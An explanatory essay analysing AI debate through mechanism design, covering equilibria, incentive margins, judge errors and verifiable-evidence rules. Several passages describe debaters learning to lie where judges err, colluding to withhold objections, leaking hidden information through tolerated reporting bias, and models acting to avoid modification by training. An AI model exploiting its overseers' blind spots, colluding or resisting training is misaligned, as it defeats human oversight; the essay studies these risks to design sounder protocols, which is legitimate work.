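# AI debate as mechanism design: incentive compatibility and whether learning agents reach the honest equilibrium

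## Debate as a game whose rules are designed

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge picks a winner. In training, a debater earns reward by winning. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, so that rewarding only wins still produces honest answers, even on questions the judge could not settle alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most later work on debate starts from their version.

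Whether the hope holds depends a good deal on the rules, which set who may say what, how the judge decides and what the winner gets. Mechanism design is the field of economics that studies how to choose rules for people who will act in their own interests. According to the press release for the economics Nobel Prize, Leonid Hurwicz started the field and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it. Debate fits the field's definitions quite well, with two important exceptions.

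### What a mechanism is

Suppose a seller has one painting and wants it to go to whoever values it most. She doesn't know what it's worth to each bidder, and if she asks, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. So she runs a sealed-bid second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder hands in one bid in an envelope, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

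Suppose Ann values the painting at £100 and the highest bid among her rivals is r. If she bids £100, she wins whenever r is below £100 and gains £100 − r. Lowering her bid to £80 matters only if r falls between £80 and £100. If r is £90, for example, she misses a £10 gain. Raising her bid to £120 matters only if r falls between £100 and £120. If r is £110, she wins but loses £10. So Ann can't do better than bid her true value, whatever the others bid, because her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays. If the winner paid her own bid instead, Ann would gain nothing by bidding £100 and would have to work out how much less she could bid and still win. The same bidders, with the same valuations, therefore behave differently when the payment rule changes.

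This example has all the parts of a mechanism. The designer (the seller) wants an outcome that depends on facts she lacks. The agents hold those facts, and economists call what an agent privately knows its type. Each agent sends a message, here a bid. The designer turns the messages into a result using an outcome rule she announced beforehand. Each agent's payoff depends on the result and on its type.

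*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives the textbook test of whether a mechanism succeeds. Write θ for the agents' types, f(θ) for the outcome the designer would choose if she knew them, and g(s) for the outcome the rules produce when the agents play strategies s. The mechanism implements f if g(s\*) = f(θ), where s\* is the agents' best strategy. In the auction, f gives the painting to the person who values it most, s\* is bidding one's value, and g gives the painting to the highest bidder, so the two outcomes match. Economists use several definitions of "best". Ann's truthful bidding meets the strongest one. It is a dominant strategy, which means it is at least as good as any other whatever her rivals do.

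### The game of 2018

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version of debate in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

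Step 5 makes this a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as when two friends bet £10 on a coin toss.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a list of everything relevant to holidays, and each step is chosen by an opponent looking for the weakest point. Because the debate follows a single line, a debater may not change its answer halfway. If Alice answers "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she loses, because Bali was already enough to show that Alaska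 isn't the best choice.

The approach rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical matter, but in some settings it can be proved, as their example of counting primes shows. Suppose the debate is about how many primes there are below 1,024. The true number is 172, and Alice claims 173. The rules require her to split her claim into one count for the numbers below 512 (truly 97) and one for the rest (truly 75). Her two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice must then split that count in the same way. After ten halvings, a false claim about a single number remains, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. However Alice splits her counts, Bob can refute her by picking a false one each time, and the judge only has to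 check the addition and test one number, without counting the primes.

The general result is a theorem about computational complexity in which an efficient algorithm H replaces the human judge. With no debaters, H can only answer questions it can work out directly. With one agent who offers evidence x, H can settle any question whose correct answer has a proof that is easy to check. With two agents debating a question q, Alice wins if she has some x such that H(q, x, y) comes out in her favour for every reply y from Bob. Each further turn adds another "there is some" or "for every". If the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes the question of who wins a turn-limited game of Go, so it is far beyond what H could do alone.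 The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that H doesn't make mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows how much one rule can matter. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel each to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could fake a pixel. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it. The researchers then dropped that requirement and let the liar win on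 any wrong guess by the judge, while keeping the judge, the images and the method of choosing moves the same. The honest side's win rate fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, the same rule change lowered it from 85.2% to 59.7%.

Several other rules in the proposal come from the same sort of reasoning:

- Nobody assigns the sides, so no debater has to defend something false (the digit experiment is an exception, made for the sake of measurement).
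- Exposing one flaw in the opponent's case is enough to win, even if the opponent made other good points. Without this rule the debate couldn't shrink to a single line.
- The judge should reward a debater who says the question is too hard, if the debater can defend that too.
- The payoffs stay zero-sum. It is tempting to reward both debaters when both seem honest, but then two debaters could agree on a consistent pair of lies and collect together.

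Irving and colleagues also worry that scoring debates only as wins or losses gives a debater who is behind a reason to gamble, possibly by saying something misleading. A graded score between −1 and 1 would penalize gambles that worsen the average result, though it requires more of the judge.

### Lining the two up

The parts of the auction and the parts of the debate correspond as follows.

| Part of a mechanism | Second-price auction | Debate |
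|---|---|---|
| Designer | the seller | the developer who trains the debaters |
| Agents | the bidders | the two debaters |
| Private information | what the painting is worth to each bidder | what the debaters know, or can work out, about the question |
| Messages | one sealed bid each | an answer, then statements in turn |
| Outcome rule | highest bid wins and pays the second-highest | the judge's verdict on the debate |
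| Payoffs | value minus price, or nothing | reward for a win, an equal loss for a defeat |
| What the designer wants | the painting goes to whoever values it most | the true answer wins |

The judge belongs in the row for the outcome rule because it has no payoff of its own in this game and so isn't a player. An auctioneer knows exactly what her rule is, because it is arithmetic. A debate designer can write instructions for the judge (the 2018 paper suggests telling the judge to pick whoever said the most useful true thing), but the rule the debaters face is whatever the judge actually does, including errors such as favoring long answers, which rewards debaters for length.

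Private information is also distributed differently than in an auction, where each bidder knows only her own valuation. Two debaters running on the same model know roughly the same things, while the judge knows less. This helps the designer, because each debater probably knows what the other would like to hide and has a reason to bring it up.

Much of the literature uses "multi-agent debate" for a different procedure, and the table shows how it differs. In the version that *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formalises, several copies of a language model answer a question independently. Each copy then sees all the answers from the previous round and revises its own, and after a fixed number of rounds the most common answer wins. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses the same scheme, taken from earlier work by Du and colleagues. The vote serves as the outcome rule, but there is no judge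 to persuade and no copy gains at another's expense. The payoff row of the table is empty for this scheme, so the copies have no incentive to lie and the question of incentive compatibility does not arise.

Results from that literature are therefore poor evidence for or against the 2018 game. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), one small model averaged 72% over seven benchmarks when it answered alone and 77% when several copies voted without discussion. Such voting accounted for most of the gains that people had credited to debate. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three rounds of discussion brought limited gains in accuracy and more cases where every copy agreed on a wrong answer. Both papers tested how copies of a model influence each other when none has an incentive to object. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the same distinction and calls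 the competitive kind "judge-mediated debate". From here on, "debate" means judge-mediated debate.

### Two ways in which debaters are not bidders

Ann already valued the painting at £100 when she met the seller, who could change what she paid but not what she wanted. In debate, the designer writes the payoff, because it is a training reward computed by the developer's code. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda page from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a version of this point. It notes that in most of economics the utility function of the party sending information is fixed, whereas reinforcement learning can modify an AI's utility function in response to what the AI did before.

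A developer can also increase rewards of this sort without spending money. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows how far that could go in theory. Its mechanism scores each agent on how well its report about itself predicts the other agent's report, and multiplies the score by a factor Λ. If a false report lowers the agent's expected score by at least Λδ, and the agent's own preferences give it at most M to gain by lying, then any Λ of at least M/δ makes honesty optimal. The construction needs agents of different types to hold different beliefs about each other, and a designer who knows those beliefs. An auctioneer who tried to outbid every private motive like this would run out of money, but a developer only has to change a constant. Increasing the reward for winning a debate is just as easy, but it strengthens the incentive to do whatever wins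 with the actual judge, so it promotes honesty only if honesty is what wins.

Bergemann and colleagues wrote their paper because the designer chooses the reward, but the trained model's preferences may not match it. They model an agent's payoff as the sum of the reward and the agent's own preference, which the designer doesn't know because pretraining and later training shape a model's preferences in ways nobody can yet determine. UK AISI raises a related worry, that a model which knows it is in training may act to avoid being modified. The 2018 game excludes both problems by assuming that each debater's only aim is to maximise its probability of winning.

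The other difference is that bidders exist before the auction, whereas developers create debaters by training them on debates. They use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely after high reward and less likely after low reward. A model whose answer persuades the judge, for instance, becomes slightly more likely to give that sort of answer again. Irving and colleagues propose doing this through self-play, in which a model trains against itself or a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. Self-play keeps the two sides equally strong and makes the opponent harder to beat at about the right pace. Once training is over, the developer can stop the game after step 2 and use the answer without holding a debate. A loophole in the rules therefore does more harm than one bad verdict, because training rewards the debater for using it, and the habit can carry over into answers that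 no opponent will challenge.

### From equilibria to trained agents

The second difference is a problem for theory, because theorems about mechanisms describe what happens at an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Everyone driving on the left is an example, because a driver who alone switched to the right would risk a crash. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

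Other guarantees use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response, as when a supermarket posts its prices for the week and the shop across the road then sets its own. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier debate protocol with this type of guarantee. Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy Alice might commit to, but the reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li, Xun and colleagues' own protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, like Ann's truthful bid. They also say that dominant strategies are much more stable and tractable to train for in practice. They cite no experiment for this, but it seems plausible because a debater with a dominant strategy can keep practising the same thing, while a follower may have to learn a new reply each time the leader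 changes strategy.

Even so, a proof that an equilibrium exists and is honest doesn't show that training will reach it. Irving and colleagues note that real debaters will play only approximately well, and they call their hope that play close to the equilibrium is still honest "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training might go round in circles. Once both debaters have learned to be honest, they no longer encounter lies and forget how to expose them, so one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the paper, says that self-play has worked well for Go and other games but comes with no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play. The digit experiment doesn't show whether learning debaters would reach the equilibrium, because its debaters didn't learn anything. Their moves came from a search program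 that tried thousands of continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, which is about as close to an exact optimiser as one could get.

An auctioneer can explain to Ann why she should bid her true value, and she can check the argument. A debater trained by reinforcement learning instead learns from wins and losses against an opponent that keeps changing, as decided by a judge who is sometimes wrong. When can we use a guarantee about equilibria to predict what agents trained this way will do?

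## What incentive compatibility requires of a debate

Incentive compatibility means that honesty is a best strategy for each debater. This definition does not specify what a debater may assume about its opponent and about the facts, and economists have a different term for each set of assumptions. Honesty here means arguing for what one believes, so an honest debater can still be wrong.

### The forms of incentive compatibility

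A debater's expected payoff is u(a, b, θ), where a is its strategy, b is its opponent's strategy, and θ represents the facts, including what each debater knows. The honest strategy is h.

| Form | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy | u(h, b, θ) ≥ u(a, b, θ) for every a, b and θ | Honesty is best against every opponent, on every question |
| Ex post | u(h, h, θ) ≥ u(a, h, θ) for every a and θ | Honesty is best against an honest opponent, on every question |
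| Bayesian | the average of u(h, h, θ) is at least the average of u(a, h, θ), for every a | Honesty is best against an honest opponent, on average over what the debater doesn't know |
| Approximate | any of the above, with a shortfall of up to ε | No other strategy gains more than ε |

Unlike a second-price auction, an ordinary debate can't make honesty a dominant strategy, because the best thing to say depends on the opponent. If the opponent gives up whenever it hears a statistic, inventing one may beat every honest argument, and a debater who meets that opponent in training will learn to invent statistics.

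The protocol of Li and colleagues comes close to dominance. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and Bob picks one at random, with probabilities that the protocol prescribes, repeating until the judge can check a single small claim. If Alice's answer is right and she has an argument that a few small errors wouldn't overturn, she wins every time by arguing honestly, and no strategy can improve on that. Bob's prescribed strategy is only approximately dominant. In a single run, his random picks are guaranteed only some minimum probability of catching a lie, and he would do better by going straight to the lie if he knew where it was. After many runs he catches a lying Alice almost every time, so no other strategy could do much better.

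The ex post condition assumes an honest opponent, but it has to hold on every question, so a single misconception in the judge is enough to break it. If the judge firmly believes that bats are blind, a debater who knows this does better by agreeing than by telling the truth. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the smallest claims are true exactly when the judge says they are.

The Bayesian condition allows dishonesty to be the better strategy on some questions, as long as honesty is better on average. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard, under which a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to give correct answers to almost all questions from some distribution. For free-form debates before a fallible judge, approximate Bayesian incentive compatibility is probably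 the most a designer can achieve.

### One honest equilibrium or only honest equilibria

A debate may have both honest and dishonest equilibria, just as everyone driving on the right and everyone driving on the left are both equilibria. A government can announce which side it wants and drivers will follow, but a developer can't choose the debaters' equilibrium that way. Training moves debaters towards whatever earns the most reward against their current opponents. If they reach a dishonest equilibrium, neither gains by changing strategy alone.

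So it isn't enough for a debate to have an honest equilibrium if it also has dishonest ones. That is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask about every equilibrium, and the hope in the 2018 proposal concerned all Nash equilibria. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out the argument a developer would need for trusting a model trained this way. It adds the requirement that honesty remain the equilibrium for debaters with realistic computational limits, so that training can reach it.

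Zero-sum payoffs help because they limit when two different debating styles can both be equilibria. Suppose each debater can either be modest or exaggerate, and two debaters with the same style each win half the time. Let x be an exaggerator's chance of beating a modest opponent. If x is below 1/2, two exaggerators aren't in equilibrium, because either would gain by becoming modest. If x is above 1/2, two modest debaters aren't in equilibrium, because either would gain by exaggerating. Both pairs can be equilibria only if x is exactly 1/2. Without zero-sum payoffs, both pairs could be stable at once, just as it is stable for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right.

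With more than two debaters, the outcome can depend on details unrelated to the truth. In the model of *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), several agents answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and a human then selects an answer based on how many agents gave it. The paper uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent would play a best reply at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In equilibrium, the agents all give the same answer, and which answer they give depends on whether the number of agents is odd or even.

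### The incentive margin

To rule out dishonest equilibria, protocol designers usually prove two guarantees. Completeness means that a debater with the true answer can win with probability at least c against any opponent, by arguing honestly. Soundness means that for anything a dishonest debater does, the opponent has a reply that keeps its chance of winning at or below s. The incentive margin is the difference:

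m = c − s

If a win pays +1 and a loss −1, the margin in reward is 2m.

Suppose m is positive and there is an equilibrium in which Alice gives false answers. She could win with probability c by switching to honesty, so she must already win at least that often. But soundness gives Bob a reply that limits her chance of winning to s, and he gains whatever she loses because the game is zero-sum. He would therefore switch to that reply, so this can't be an equilibrium. Bob's reply can depend on Alice's strategy, since her strategy is fixed in equilibrium, so a Stackelberg guarantee can be enough if Bob has the computing power to find the reply. The argument fails without zero-sum payoffs, because Bob might have no reason to limit Alice's chance of winning.

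The margin m can be positive but tiny. In one run of Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, while a lying Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so m is at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of times she breaks a claim down and ρ measures how easily a few errors could overturn each step. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, when in fact most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of her 66 are then false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one at random, and ρ is about 4. With five levels of this kind, the lower bound on m is 1/1,024, or about a tenth of a percentage point.

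The developer can increase the margin by repeating the debate and failing Alice if Bob ever catches her. Catching a lying Alice with 95% probability takes about 3,070 runs, while checking all of the smallest claims would take 99^5 questions, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that if every step is this sensitive and the smallest claims are all different, any protocol that only puts questions to the judge, without looking inside it, needs at least about 920 questions to be right 95% of the time.

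The margin between honesty and lying also doesn't determine which honest argument a debater chooses. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a protocol in which a debater reports a probability at each step and loses if the opponent challenges a report that is wrong by more than a set tolerance. Reports within the tolerance don't affect who wins, so the debater can lean slightly high or slightly low each time to pass the judge information about an unrelated question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They write the debater's payoff as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success at the debate, Ψ is success at the hidden aim and λ is how much the debater cares about the hidden aim. If two arguments win equally often, a debater with any λ above zero will choose the one that better serves the hidden aim, even though the verdict is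 correct either way. They propose checking for a lean that persists over several rounds, which leaves the debater less freedom but gives the judge more work.

### A worked example

Take a question with two possible answers, X and Y. A debater believes that X is true with probability q, and its opponent argues for Y. The judge picks the true answer with probability p, whatever q is. If the debater argues for X, it wins when X is true and the judge is right, and also when X is false and the judge is wrong. By its own lights, its chance of winning is:

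qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(2p − 1)/2

At q = p = 0.6 this is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the debater's edge over a coin toss is 2 percentage points.

Now suppose the opponent holds the same belief and chooses its own answer, and the judge tosses a coin if the answers match. Switching from Y to X raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 52% if the opponent argues Y, and from 48% to 50% if the opponent argues X. Arguing for X is therefore dominant in this game, with a margin of (2q − 1)(2p − 1)/2, or 2 percentage points. In the terms of the last section, c is 50% and s is 48%.

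The next table shows how quickly the edge shrinks. The last column gives the number of debates at which the edge equals the 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors).

| Debater's belief in X (q) | Judge's accuracy (p) | Chance of winning with X against Y | Debates to tell it from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% | about 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 58% | 150 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 52% | 2,400 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 50.5% | 38,400 |
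| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | no number is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 48% | 2,400, and the lesson is to lie |

Because the margin is a product, neither a good judge nor a confident debater can fully make up for weakness in the other. Even with 2,400 debates, a debater whose true win rate is 52% would pass the test only about half the time. Passing four times out of five takes about 4,900 debates.

A training algorithm has to find the same 2-point edge among results that are nearly as random as coin tosses. A debater that argues for Y half the time lowers its win rate by only 1 point, so training that gets within 1 point of the best possible win rate can still leave a debater that lies in half its debates. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds a related weakness in a formal model of learning from debates, where noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce the learner's accuracy disproportionately.

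### When the judge's errors follow a pattern

The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every question. Real judges have particular misconceptions, and a debater can learn them. A judge might be right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, where the truth sounds absurd. The judge's average accuracy is still 60%.

If the debater knows every answer (q = 1) and the opponent always argues for the other answer, a debater that is always honest wins 60% of its debates. If it can recognise the absurd-sounding questions and lies only on those, it wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 72%. Lying is the dominant strategy on those questions, so if both debaters know the truth, both will give the popular wrong answer and neither will gain by correcting it. A developer who measured only the judge's average accuracy would wrongly conclude that honesty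 was the best policy on every question.

Errors that the judge shares with the debater cause a different problem. Suppose both learned from the same sources, the debater is right 60% of the time, and the judge always agrees with its beliefs. The judge's accuracy is again 60%, and the formula predicts that an honest debater wins 52% of its debates, but it actually wins all of them. The margin in favour of honesty is now very large, but the verdicts are no more accurate than the debater's own beliefs, and training would never correct the 40% of answers on which both are wrong.

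In both cases p = 0.6 accurately describes the judge but isn't enough to predict what the debater will learn. A developer also needs to know whether the debater can tell when the judge will be wrong, and whether the debater and judge tend to be wrong on the same questions.

### Paying a debater to concede

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed a scoring rule meant to stop a debater who is behind from gambling on a lie. One side opens with a proposal, and the two sides take turns replying. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement, taken at face value, defeats the previous one. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. The scores add up until nobody has more to say or a random stop ends the debate.

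In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues instead. The judge is convinced, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This convinces the judge again. The second AI concedes, and both finish on −1.

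Demski assumes that every bad argument has a rebuttal that exposes it. A debater who has just heard a sound objection may have no answer except a convincing lie. Conceding scores 0. Lying scores 1 point at once, but the debater loses 2 points if an honest opponent then refutes the lie. The opponent will do so unless the debate stops first, which happens with probability e. Lying therefore scores 1 − 2(1 − e) = 2e − 1 on average, which is negative if e is below 1/2. In that case conceding is the best reply to an honest opponent, so honesty is an equilibrium. If refutation took away only 1 point, as in a zero-sum version, lying would score 1 − (1 − e) = e on average, which is better than conceding whenever there is any chance of having the last word.

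But the heavier penalty discourages honest objections, as Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments. If the first debater opens with a lie, the second could expose it and gain 1 point. Suppose the first debater then has a probability b of finding another lie that convinces the judge. The honest objection is worth 1 − 2b on average, so if b is above 1/2, the second debater does better to stay silent. With a penalty of 1 point, the objection would be worth 1 − b, so it would still be worth making.

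Shah also argued that the rule either cannot work or is unnecessary. If every argument, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. If honest arguments eventually reach a point that has no convincing rebuttal, and the debate is long enough to get there, the honest side wins under ordinary scoring.

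Demski largely accepted this. He added a note to the essay saying he didn't have much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. He still thought it possible that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find during training than honest rebuttals. That might be true, but it is a claim about how debaters learn, which an analysis of equilibria can't establish. His rule would create its own difficulty for training, because honest debaters concede at once and so get little practice at exposing lies.

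### Collusion between debaters

In Demski's game, every successful rebuttal gains one debater 1 point and loses the other 2, so their combined score falls by 1. Two debaters who agreed never to object would therefore score higher in total, and the judge would hear no criticism. In a win-or-lose debate, no agreement could raise their combined score, because exactly one of them always wins.

Vojtěch Kovařík, whom Demski quotes, shows how a smaller change to the payoffs can also discourage a debater from pointing out a flaw. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater mentions the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

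Some researchers nevertheless favour cooperation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that making debaters opponents can be worse for learning than having them cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes competing debaters who misrepresented evidence and used an overconfident tone to mislead the judge. It instead proposes giving each debater a payoff equal to the information its message adds about the true answer. But a developer can't calculate this payoff without knowing the answer, which she doesn't on the questions that debate is meant for. She would have to reward whatever seems informative to the judge, which brings back the problem of debaters who agree on their lies.

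Zero-sum payoffs remove the joint gain from collusion, but they don't penalize collusion. Two equally strong debaters each expect to win half their debates. If they agreed to raise only weak objections and take turns winning, each would still win half. The only deterrent is that either debater could win more often by breaking the agreement.

In self-play, the two debaters usually share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Irving and colleagues suggest also letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". But shared weights could weaken the incentive to break a deal between the debaters. If the model's goal counted both sides' results equally, every debate would give it one win and one loss, whatever it said. Training normally credits each side only with its own result, so it doesn't reward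 such a goal, but the developer has to assume that the model hasn't acquired one in some other way.

Repeated play would let debaters punish each other for breaking a deal. Irving and colleagues argue that memory of past debates doesn't change optimal play, because in a zero-sum game a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately. Their argument assumes that debaters want only to win. If both also wanted the judge to hold a certain belief, each could keep the other quiet by threatening to expose the other's lies in later debates. Demski replied in the comments that people who worry about collusion think of training too much as a relationship between people. If an algorithm trains players only on the current round of a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the better move, they will learn to defect. He made an exception for models that develop aims of their own.

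One such aim could be to avoid being modified by training. Two copies of the model would share this aim, so their debate would no longer be zero-sum in what they want. UK AISI lists an open problem about how debate would change if the models knew they were in training. It also asks what it would mean for two models to be independent, and whether AIs could make credible commitments by showing each other their code or reasoning. If they could, the judge could no longer rely on the debaters being tempted to break a deal. Even without commitments, a small shared aim could be enough to make the debaters dishonest. In the worked example, honesty gains a debater only 2 percentage points, so it would give up honesty for any aim it valued more than that.

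## Choosing the judge's rule when evidence cannot be faked

Economists call evidence verifiable if a debater can withhold it but can't forge it. Examples include statistics when the judge checks every one, the pixels in the 2018 digit experiment, and quotations that a program can look up in their source. Debaters who can't lie can still mislead by choosing what to show, so the designer has to decide how the judge should reach a verdict from statements that are true but selective.

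### What a judge can learn from silence

In *Adversary Inferences*, the American appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (1996) imagines a car salesman who never lies. The salesman says a car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon and doesn't mention the bumpers. A naive buyer might assume the car gets 40 and is safe in a crash. A sceptical buyer reasons that the salesman would have said 36 if it were true, so the figure must be exactly 35. She also concludes that the bumpers must be the weakest the law permits. By assuming the worst about everything he leaves out, she learns all she needs from the salesman alone, even though he has an interest in selling her the car.

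Easterbrook lists five conditions for this to work. The buyer must be able to check what the salesman says, with a penalty if it is false. She must also know which way he slants his claims, which facts matter and which facts he knows, and she must be able to choose well once she has the facts. The judge in an AI debate knows the slant, since each debater wants to win. But when a question is too hard for the judge, it may not know which facts matter or which ones the debaters have.

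An opposing debater might make up for a judge's lack of knowledge or scepticism. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between advocates isn't generally enough when the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. If the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and scepticism. Two debaters in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests. With unlimited time, even a naive judge will see every fact that matters, because each one helps one of the debaters, who will reveal it.

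Easterbrook doubts that this works in court. A lawyer who doesn't know what the other side knows can't always point out what that side omitted, and jurors often have no way to check evidence that one side has made up. Debaters running on the same model have less trouble spotting omissions, since they know roughly the same things. But a judge who doesn't have time to look at all the evidence still has to decide based on part of it.

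### A debate with time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a small debate in which the judge doesn't have time to hear all the evidence. Their model is abstract, but it fits one of their own examples, an argument about television. Alice thinks channel A is better, Bob prefers channel B, and a friend will decide between them. For each weekday, an expert has written a report naming the better channel. Alice and Bob have read all five reports. The friend has read none, wants the channel that is better on most days, and has time to hear only two. Neither debater can misquote a report, and each quotes only reports that favour their own channel.

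The five reports can come out in 32 ways. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these lead the friend to the wrong channel.

Suppose that only Alice speaks, and that she wins if she can quote any two reports in her favour. She then wins wrongly whenever exactly two days favour channel A, which happens in 10 of the 32 cases. The friend can make fewer mistakes by requiring Alice to quote either two reports from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or both Thursday's and Friday's. She still wins whenever at least three days favour channel A, because any three days include two from the same group. But only 4 of the 10 possible pairs now qualify, so the friend makes 4 mistakes. No rule for a single speaker does better. If Alice and Bob each quote one report at the same moment, the best rule averages 5 mistakes.

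The lowest number, 3, comes from letting Bob answer Alice under a rule like this one:

| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If channel A is better on Monday, Tuesday and Friday, Alice quotes Monday's report. Bob would need Tuesday's report to answer it, but that also favors A, so Alice wins, as she should. If A is better only on Monday and Thursday, Bob can answer either report and wins. The rule picks the wrong winner when A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday, because Bob cannot answer one of Alice's reports. It also picks the wrong winner when A is better on exactly Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because Bob can answer all three reports.

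The rule looks arbitrary. Wednesday's report is as informative about the channels as Tuesday's, yet it is useless as an answer to Monday's, and Monday's is useless as an answer to Wednesday's. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this. The reason is that the friend learns something when Bob fails to give the answer the rule requires. If Bob answers Monday with Wednesday, Tuesday must favour Alice too, so the friend has heard two reports and knows about three days. Alice then needs one of the other two days for a majority, and the chance that she has it is 75%.

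People seem to have some intuition for this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday. But people also prefer rules they can put into ordinary words, and such rules can be much less accurate. In a version with five cities instead of five weekdays, a natural rule requires the second speaker to answer a Far East city with another Far East city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule makes 7 mistakes, the fewest of any answering rule that uses only the distinction between Far East and other cities.

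Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a friend who is free to decide after hearing both reports. The rule in the table is still an equilibrium, but so is a simpler pattern, which they call particularly natural and which makes 7 mistakes. A judge who announces the rule in the table and sticks to it avoids the risk of ending up with the simpler pattern.

Allowing claims without proof would remove all the mistakes. Suppose Alice names three days on which she says channel A is better, and Bob wins if he can show that it isn't better on one of them. If Alice has a majority, she names three true days and Bob has no answer. If she doesn't, at least one of her three claims is false and Bob can show it. The friend reads at most one report and is always right. The prime-counting debate works the same way. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this mechanism but set it aside, because they want to study how debaters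 answer each other's arguments. The mechanism shows that banning unproved statements prevents lies but can also make the judge less accurate.

### When the revelation principle fails

There are too many possible rules to try them all. For most mechanisms, economists avoid the search with a theorem called the revelation principle. If any agent can claim to be of any type, the designer only has to consider rules under which agents report their types and do best by reporting truthfully. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973.

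The proof starts with any rule that works and gives each agent a go-between who knows how every type would play. The agent reports its type, and the go-between plays that type's strategy. Lying gains the agent nothing, because it could always have played the other type's strategy itself. So truthful reports produce the same outcome as the original rule.

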